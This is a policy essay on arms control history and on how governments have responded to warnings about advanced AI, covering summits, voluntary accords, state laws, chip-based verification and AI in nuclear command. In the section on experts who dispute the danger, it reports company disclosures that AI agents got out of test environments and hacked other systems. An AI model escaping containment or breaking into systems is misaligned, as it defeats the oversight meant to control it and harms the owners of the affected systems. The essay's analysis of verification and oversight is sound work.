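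The INF Treaty fits the second path closely. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987 about how much verification to demand, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had written in late 1986 about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra affair and his party's losses in that year's elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped to make the treaty possible, though she acknowledges that few precise accounts exist of what Soviet leaders thought of Reagan's troubles.

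The other two cases fit Vaynman's theory less well. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had just taken office in 1963, and a foreign crisis seems to have mattered more than domestic change. Their treaty had no inspections because it covered only tests that outsiders could already detect. In 1991 Soviet politics was extremely volatile, which clearly prompted Bush to act, but he avoided both a treaty and monitoring because they would have taken too long. The theory covers formal agreements, so Bush's initiatives don't refute it, but they suggest that too much volatility can leave no time to design inspections.

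Volatility can also fail to produce an agreement. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and neither of the two successions before Gorbachev's brought a nuclear treaty. Vaynman could reply that Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko gave the Americans little reason to expect a new policy. That is plausible, but unless analysts judge in advance which changes of leader create real doubt, the theory could explain every outcome. Her claim is about what makes agreements more likely, so comparing all 225 agreements with periods that produced none is a better test than any single case.

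### Shocks that led nowhere

Some arms control measures have followed a shock, and campaigners and officials often say that leaders act only after one. The test ban followed the Cuban crisis, and the 1991 cuts followed a coup. But several other serious shocks led to no agreement or made one harder to reach.

| Shock | What happened to arms control |
|---|---|
| Soviet downing of the U-2, 1960 | A nearly finished test ban collapsed |
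| Berlin crisis, 1961 | Both superpowers resumed testing |
| False warnings of attack in the United States, 1979 and 1980 | The Senate never voted on SALT II, and both sides kept building |
| False warning of attack in the Soviet Union, September 1983 | Talks on missiles in Europe collapsed two months later |
| Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, 2022 | Russia suspended New START the next year |

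A near-miss can easily leave leaders unmoved. According to The Conversation, Soviet computers reported in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that the report was false. The incident stayed secret for years, so it could not have alarmed voters or Reagan. Hiroshima was the largest shock of all, yet the plans for international control that followed it failed.

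Leaders have also acted without a recent shock. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I almost ten years after the Cuban crisis, once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers did not follow a disaster either.

Shocks are common enough that one will often come before a treaty by chance. If serious crises happened at random about once every three years, the chance of at least one in any four-year period would be 1 − e^(−4/3), or about 74 percent. The INF Treaty came four years after the war scare, so the sequence alone is weak evidence that the scare caused it. Reagan's diary and later remarks are better evidence, because in them he described how the scare affected his thinking.

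Studying only successes causes the same problem for other explanations. Negotiators had a solution ready in all three cases, but they also had one in 1960 and in 1999, when the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban. Leaders wanted an agreement in all three, but they also wanted one at Reykjavik. To learn how much any of these conditions helps, researchers have to compare the successes with cases where the same condition was present and no agreement followed.

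Later attempts to repeat the 1991 method offer one such comparison. In 2001 George W. Bush cited his father's initiatives when he proposed that the United States and Russia make large cuts without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and they compromised on the very short Moscow Treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration that would lower New START's limit to about 1,000 warheads each, partly to avoid another fight in the Senate. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Neither government had the reason to hurry that both had in 1991, when they feared losing control of the weapons they were giving up.

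## Are governments responding differently to warnings about AI?

Governments began discussing the dangers of advanced AI about as quickly as they did those of the atomic bomb. Twenty-eight countries met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, eight months after the first widely read open letter about them. The United Nations had created its Atomic Energy Commission less than six months after Hiroshima. That commission never produced any limits, and neither have the international talks on AI, but several governments have passed binding AI laws at home.

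### Who gave the warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on large technological risks, organised several of the best-known appeals.

| Date | Appeal | What it asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on giant AI experiments | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | 31,810 |
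| February 2024 | Letter with the Elders | "Long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
| 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 |

No government ordered the pause that the 2023 letter requested, and no leading laboratory paused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

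The people now giving warnings have much better access to leaders than Szilard, who never got to see Truman. The heads of AI companies who signed regularly meet presidents and prime ministers. But they also sell the technology they warn about and have kept building it, so a politician can easily suspect them of advertising their products' power or of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors.

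The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other public figures. They and their co-signatories complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* that too many leaders "lack the political will or capability to take decisive action". This wording separates will from capability, whereas Post and colleagues' definition of political will does not. The signatories were cautious in what they said about AI. They admitted that nobody yet knew how significant the risks were. They asked governments to start building global governance but named no treaty or date, so a leader could agree with all of this without taking any particular action.

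Later appeals have been more demanding. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Experts who dispute the danger or the remedy

In 1945 hardly anyone with access to the facts doubted that the atomic bomb would work, whereas AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent. Many estimates were much higher, and many were close to zero. The survey is now three years old and its figures are guesses, but a politician who asks two eminent researchers may still get opposite answers.

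Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they reject the usual remedies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and will therefore determine how quickly it has effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

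People who favour resilience disagree with the campaigners largely over whether an AI system could do irreversible harm before institutions adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. To a campaigner, this looks like an early loss of control. Someone who favours resilience could reply that the victims needed better security, as they would have against human hackers. More incidents may not settle the disagreement, because each side can interpret them as support for its own view.

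Others think regulation is the greater danger. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in 2026 that unnecessary regulation was "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster.

### From safety to impact

The titles of the international AI summits changed along with their subject. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

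At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. The Paris summit gave more attention to investment and access. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

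The United States and more than 80 other countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, which MeriTalk notes matched the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists rejecting global governance among the themes of his speech.

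The number of countries signing the AI summit declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations' subject moved away from danger. Researchers who study treaties call this a trade-off between depth and participation, since more states will join an agreement that requires less of them. In September 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation and discourage creating new regulators. G20 ministers also issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and growth.

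The change reflects the interests of poorer countries as well as any loss of nerve. Many of these countries have no advanced AI companies of their own. As Chatham House points out, they care more about getting computing power and data than about restraining laboratories in California. Hosts who invite them to a summit have to discuss what they want.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

The American government regulated AI lightly even before Trump returned to office. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back. In August 2026 the administration and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review the most capable new models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The text stayed confidential, and that September advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it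 (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

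The accord initially set no deadlines. A government task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December to set them. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are supposed to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

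This is better follow-through than Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ever received. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and anyone can check in January whether the companies have hired auditors. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

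Other leaders made proposals of their own in November.

| Initiative | Dates | Enforcement | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | First steps due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | Six American companies |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | None | None | France and five other countries, without the United States or China |
| António Guterres's call for a global framework | Within a year | Independent oversight proposed | Addressed to all countries |
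| Manchester Compact | To be negotiated in 2027 | Independent checks proposed | The United States and China both belong to the G20 |
| Trump and Xi on military AI | None | None | The United States and China |

The ten companies behind the Paris Call include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made his call on 23 November, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

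Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction and asked nations to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will be seeking agreement from the same governments that endorsed light regulation in September.

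### What Trump and Xi said

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The two had disagreed in much the same way at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

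Xi sounds closer to the campaigners, but China has given up little by taking this position. In Shenzhen, he also called AI an engine of growth and urged the region's economies to adopt it more widely. Chatham House thinks China could not accept inspections that let outsiders see its companies' models and training methods. An enforceable limit would probably need inspections of this kind.

Trump and Xi did agree on some small things. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reported. The declaration they issued there with Putin did not mention AI.

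Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The United States can impose this limit without an agreement, and in Maurer's terms it is a limit in pursuit of advantage. It may slow Chinese AI, but it also gives China a reason to distrust American proposals for joint restraint.

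### Laws that already bind

Several legislatures have gone further than the presidents.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
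| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

According to The Next Web (August 2026), the European Commission can test AI models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the AI agents that had hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the European law exempts research, which might include the tests in which the hacking happened. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026.

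These laws require companies to disclose, assess and report, but none of them limits how capable a model may be. In that respect they resemble an arms treaty that provides for inspections but doesn't limit weapons. They still show that governments can impose duties on very rich companies within a few years of the first warnings. A government that regulates companies on its own territory doesn't need a rival's consent, and it already has courts and inspectors.

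The American state laws on AI may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override them, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July, and the Republicans' loss of Congress in November could make the framework harder to pass.

### The four parts of political will

Post and colleagues' definition helps to explain why domestic law has moved ahead of international limits.

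| Part | Domestic rules on disclosure | An international limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough decision makers | Present in the EU and three American states | Missing: Trump opposes strict rules, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate |
| Common understanding of the problem | Partial: lawmakers agree at least that serious incidents matter | Weak: Burnham fears self-improving AI, while Trump sees a few bad elements |
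| Commitment | Fines, deadlines and some staff | Speeches and voluntary promises |
| Workable solution | Reports and audits | No agreed way to check |

The public seems to favour some regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Pew survey the same year, 50 percent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. But people can support rules in a survey without giving anything up, and many who wanted a nuclear freeze in the 1980s never let it decide their vote. These answers are also weak evidence of concern about superintelligence, since a person may want AI rules because of scams or lost jobs.

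Chatham House says AI is still a peripheral concern for decision makers but expects that to change within two years. That assessment already looks out of date for the biggest powers, because Trump and Xi discussed AI at both of their autumn meetings. Their disagreement over regulation is now a bigger obstacle than inattention.

### What differs from the bomb

In 1945 the American government owned every plant that made bomb material, so Truman could have stopped production with an order. Private companies own most advanced AI and know far more about it than the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, which equals the institute's two-year budget about every two hours.

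Because AI companies are privately owned, governments can use ordinary law on them, which they cannot do with a foreign weapons laboratory. But private ownership also creates a new kind of wealthy domestic opponent. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025.

The civilian benefits may matter even more. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is attractive because it saves both sides money they would waste on an arms race. But suppose two countries each spend 3 units on AI and get back 4 units in medicines, software and other useful things. If they stopped, each would save 3 but lose 4, a net loss of 1. A limit would then make sense only if each country valued the reduction in danger at more than 1, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. The planners of 1946 faced a milder form of this problem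 with nuclear power, which promised electricity but had not yet produced any for sale.

Companies also release AI systems faster than diplomats negotiate. The 2023 letter called for laboratories to stop at the level of GPT-4, and within about a year several had models at that level. An agreement that named a particular model or ability could be out of date before countries ratified it.

### Counting chips

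Most proposals for checking compliance with a limit on AI start with computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. California's law also uses computing power, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. In practice a training run might use 40 percent of that, so one chip would do about 3 × 10²¹ calculations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A government could find a building like that by satellite, but it couldn't tell from the images whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

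Inspectors would therefore need some information from the chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips and ask the owner to explain what those chips had been doing. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, and inspectors check 100 of them and always recognise a forbidden run. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year.

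| | Now | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the forbidden run | 32,000 | About 1,200 |
| Share of the declared chips | 3.2% | 0.12% |
| Chance that 100 checks find it | 96% | 11% |

After three years, the inspectors would have to check about 2,700 chips to have the same chance of success. Negotiators could lower the permitted computing power every year, but the limit would then begin to apply to ordinary businesses. Neither measure would help with chips that a country had hidden.

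The checks also run into the transparency–security trade-off. Anyone who copies a snapshot of a model has stolen the model itself, which may have cost billions. Shavit's scheme is designed to avoid this by having the chip's owner keep the data and letting inspectors verify short digital fingerprints of it. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked on a similar principle, but engineers built it for a single factory after the two governments had decided they wanted a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone" of technologies hardest to limit. Chip counting makes the very largest training runs a little easier to limit than that judgement suggests.

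### Too early, then too late

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) would predict the weak international response to AI. It argues that uncertainty and unequal access block strong rules early on, and that by the time those problems ease, lock-in limits how strong the rules can be. The few countries that have most of a new technology want freedom to profit from it, while the others want protection or a share.

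A calculation, which is not Rabitz's own, shows how the two forces combine. Suppose that after *t* years governments can agree on a share 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) of the useful rules, and that lock-in has left a share e^(−0.05*t*) of the benefit still available. The benefit they can get is the product of the two, which peaks at about 38 percent in year 11 and stays above 30 percent from about year 5 to year 22. If both processes run three times as fast, the peak is no lower, but the benefit stays above 30 percent only from about 19 months to seven years, and SALT II alone took nearly seven years to negotiate.

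Rabitz also argues that weak early rules become part of the lock-in, because governments later make them binding without changing much of their content. His main example is nuclear safety. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on two treaties, but these covered warnings and assistance after an accident, not prevention. A 1994 convention then turned existing voluntary standards into law and left reporting and review weak.

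AI rules seem to be developing the same way. The companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California and New York now require them to. The audits in the White House accord could become legally required next. If so, the details that six companies and a task force settle this winter may matter for a long time, even though they aren't binding yet.

Rabitz illustrates the theory with only two cases, synthetic biology and nuclear power, and nobody can observe the better rules that governments would have made without lock-in. AI may not follow the pattern. Uncertainty about a reactor falls as engineers gain experience with it, but AI keeps changing, so experience with one generation of models is less useful for understanding the next. Advanced AI could also stay concentrated in the United States and China, in which case their conflict of interest with the rest of the world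 would continue.

### AI in nuclear command

AI is most directly linked to nuclear danger through command and control, the network of sensors, computers and people that detects an attack and passes on an order to fire. In March 2026 the head of American nuclear forces said AI was "now integral" to his command's work, mainly for interpreting large amounts of data, according to Daryl Kimball's July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball warned that faster processing may leave people less time to question what they see.

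The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, invited China and Russia to make the same promise and suggested that the P5 adopt it as a common rule. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not made the same promise, and the P5 have not made one jointly.

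The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. A year later it passed another on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the United States opposed along with Russia. In May 2026 a reference to human control was removed from a draft under negotiation by members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments that accept human control in their own statements have been reluctant to accept other states' wording of it.

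Trump and Xi may have widened the promise in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". The account also comes from one minister's interview, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

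Whether an officer questions an AI warning or just confirms it could matter in a crisis. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack in a given year is 0.1 percent, and an AI warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of years without one. When the system reports an attack, the chance that it is real is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 9 percent. An officer who knows this, or senses it as Stanislav Petrov seems to have done in 1983, will wait for other evidence. An officer who has learned to trust the system, and has six minutes to decide, may just confirm what it reports. A human is involved in both cases, and no foreign inspector could tell which kind of officer was on duty.

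## What can diplomats do when leaders are unwilling?

When leaders will not cut their weapons, diplomats can propose a smaller step, such as giving warning before each missile test. They can also try to build support for cuts, which is slower and much less certain to work. Most people who work on arms control do some of both, but the two approaches have very different records.

### Hotlines and launch warnings

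During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, between Washington and Moscow. Both used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline why American aircraft were heading for the area.

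| Agreement | What the two countries promised | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct link for written messages between the two capitals | Yes; they later added satellite links and fax |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Immediate warning of any accident or unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear explosion; advance notice of missile tests aimed beyond their own territory towards the other country | Yes; it has no end date |
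| Launch notification, May 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the launch and impact areas | Yes; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |

These agreements have outlasted most of the treaties that limited weapons, partly because they require so little. Governments did not have to give up missiles or admit inspectors, and presidents did not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Cheating is also hard, because satellites can detect an unannounced launch. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about half an hour before it fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, even though the 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range.

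Advance notice of a rocket launch helps only if it reaches the other country's radar crews. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the message never got to them. They reported a possible attack, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike.

China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 but has no equivalent with the United States. In May 2026, the United States, Britain and France suggested a notification system for the P5 that would cover space launches as well as ballistic missiles. This is probably the easiest useful agreement the five governments could reach, though it would not limit the size of their arsenals.

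### Stopping while the other side stops

Governments can also restrain themselves if their rivals do the same, as Bush and Gorbachev did with tactical weapons in 1991. Nuclear powers have twice halted testing this way. The first halt began in 1958 and lasted less than three years. According to CEA (2026), the French atomic energy commission, the Soviet Union announced a new halt in October 1991, and France, the United States and Britain followed a year later. France broke its halt for a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996, and China stopped testing in 1996. None of the five has openly tested since.

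The halts of the 1990s had advantages that the earlier one lacked. American laboratories could study their warheads with computers, and governments soon had a treaty and a monitoring network, even though the treaty never took effect. The American halt, though called voluntary, also depended on domestic support, because Congress imposed it in 1992.

This kind of restraint can end because of a mistake. Suppose each of two countries has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has tested in secret. Either country would resume its own tests if it reached that conclusion. The chance that neither makes this mistake in ten years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If better instruments cut each country's yearly chance of error to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without a mistake rises to about 82 percent.

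Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, has tried persuasion too. According to Good Morning America, he told Russia's foreign minister in Moscow that an unconstrained return to testing was in no state's interest.

### Instruments at the test sites

The May 2026 proposal would also address suspicions about secret tests. France, Britain and the United States called for talks on improving the ability to detect nuclear tests "of any yield". In an October speech for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball recalled that campaigners had suggested monitoring at test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that runs the weapons laboratories, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments compress nuclear material with explosives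 without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Kimball described two sets of instruments that could help detect nuclear tests. Neutron detectors inside the experimental facilities would show whether a chain reaction had started. Extra monitoring stations on or near the old test ranges in Russia, China and the United States would pick up explosions of several tons or more that distant stations might miss. An independent body or the existing monitoring organisation could run them.

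The detectors would reveal less than a team of inspectors with cameras, but the host would still have to trust equipment beside some of its most secret work. There is a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site. The measurements helped the two countries agree on how to check an older treaty limiting the size of tests.

Extra stations would be useful even if they could not detect the smallest tests. Kimball cites a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences that found that tests below about 10 tons have little or no value for designing new warheads, especially for countries with long testing experience. But satisfying a critic who insists on proof that nobody has tested at any yield would also require the neutron detectors.

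None of the governments that would have to host the instruments seems eager. The United States supports the proposal but has attacked the test ban as unverifiable. Some diplomats found its presentation in October "confrontational", according to the Arms Control Association. CNN reported that the Trump administration had discussed exchanging visits to test sites with China, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that offer. Russia would have to admit equipment to its Arctic test site while refusing to admit American inspectors to its missile bases. Deep Cuts, a project of American, Russian and German specialists, notes that the United States, China and Russia have long suspected one another of tiny tests, which gives them reason to want the instruments but also to distrust the people who install them.

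Kimball says an internal planning document from February gives the American laboratories until the end of 2028 to carry out Trump's order on testing. The laboratories could conduct a simple test within six to ten months. A 1974 treaty with Moscow requires 200 days' notice, so diplomats might have about half a year to try to stop it.

### A freeze that satellites could watch

In December 2026, Kimball proposed in the Arms Control Association's magazine that the P5 freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to those they already have. Campaigners had already asked for a freeze on launchers at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring, and a joint statement published by the Arms Control Association gave estimates of the numbers.

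| Government | Long-range launchers | Main obstacle to a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer than 800 | Many officials want a larger force to deter Russia and China together |
| Russia | Fewer than 800 | It wants American policy to change before any talks |
| China | About 550, including empty silos | It would remain behind the two largest arsenals |
| France and Britain | About 96 together | France has announced an increase |

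Governments can count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, so they could check a launcher freeze without inspectors. But satellite images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. A country whose 200 missiles each carried one warhead but had room for three could go from 200 warheads to 600 without adding a launcher. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026) estimates that the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kimball's proposed promise not to add warheads would prevent this if every country kept it, but nobody could be sure they were keeping it without inspections like those under New START.

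The Arms Control Association's *NGO Statement for the 3rd Preparatory Meeting* suggested that the United States and Russia restart data exchanges and inspections, and fall back on satellites and other intelligence if this was not feasible.

American critics raised objections when Putin offered to keep the New START limits for another year. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin, and argues that the United States will probably soon face two nuclear equals. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, cites Trump's remark that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years, and infers from it that China is adding about 200 warheads a year, twice the earlier estimate. At that rate, China would go from roughly 600 warheads to about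 1,600 in five years. That is close to New START's limit on deployed warheads but less than half of the American military stockpile of about 3,700.

Their concern about China is serious, but it also supports a freeze, provided the freeze stops the growth of China's arsenal. A launcher freeze would do this only partly, because China could still fill its empty silos. Beijing might find that loophole attractive, but Washington would probably reject the freeze because of it.

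France supports talks that could eventually cover nuclear forces, but only "on an equitable basis", because it and Britain have far fewer weapons than the largest powers. A freeze would satisfy this condition only if France decided that keeping its arsenal small was fair. The proposal would therefore require five leaders to hold back programmes they value, which takes much more political will than setting up a hotline.

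### A landmine ban without the largest armies

Governments can also write a treaty without waiting for the most powerful states. In May 1996, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who could act only by consensus, agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting the delegates to return in December 1997 to sign a ban, which governments had not yet negotiated. Most of the delegates had no warning of the invitation.

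Austria supplied a draft treaty, and governments that favoured a ban worked on it in a series of meetings with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Full participants had to endorse the goal of a total ban beforehand, and the rules allowed a vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, a long delay before it had to comply, and permission to keep some mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and Bill Clinton decided not to sign. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa.

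The members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The United States stayed out but largely stopped using such mines for many years. Casualties have risen again with recent wars, and Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025, five European members that feared a Russian attack began to leave.

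Excluding the objectors let the other states agree on a strong text quickly. It helped that most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, and that a member benefited by clearing mines from its own land whether or not Russia joined.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied much of this method. Governments held three conferences on the human effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to start negotiations. Four of the P5 voted against, and China abstained. The talks, which no nuclear-armed state attended, ran for about four weeks in all in 2017, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. On 7 July, the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against.

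The treaty forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. A nuclear-armed state can disarm and then join, or join first and disarm by an agreed deadline. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) also lists duties such as helping victims, cleaning up affected territory and encouraging other states to join. No country has yet destroyed nuclear weapons under the treaty, because no member has had any since it took effect in 2021.

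The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

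The delegates also agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and groups offering help, but they postponed a trust fund that would have provided steadier funding. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that 75 members, 26 countries that had signed but not ratified, and 46 observers took part. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

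In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff told the delegates that the treaty had strengthened norms against nuclear threats, use and testing but had "not put adequate pressure" on nuclear-armed states to disarm. She asked them to concentrate on pressing the United States, Russia and China to negotiate and freeze their forces. Her criticism carries more weight because her organisation shares the treaty's goal.

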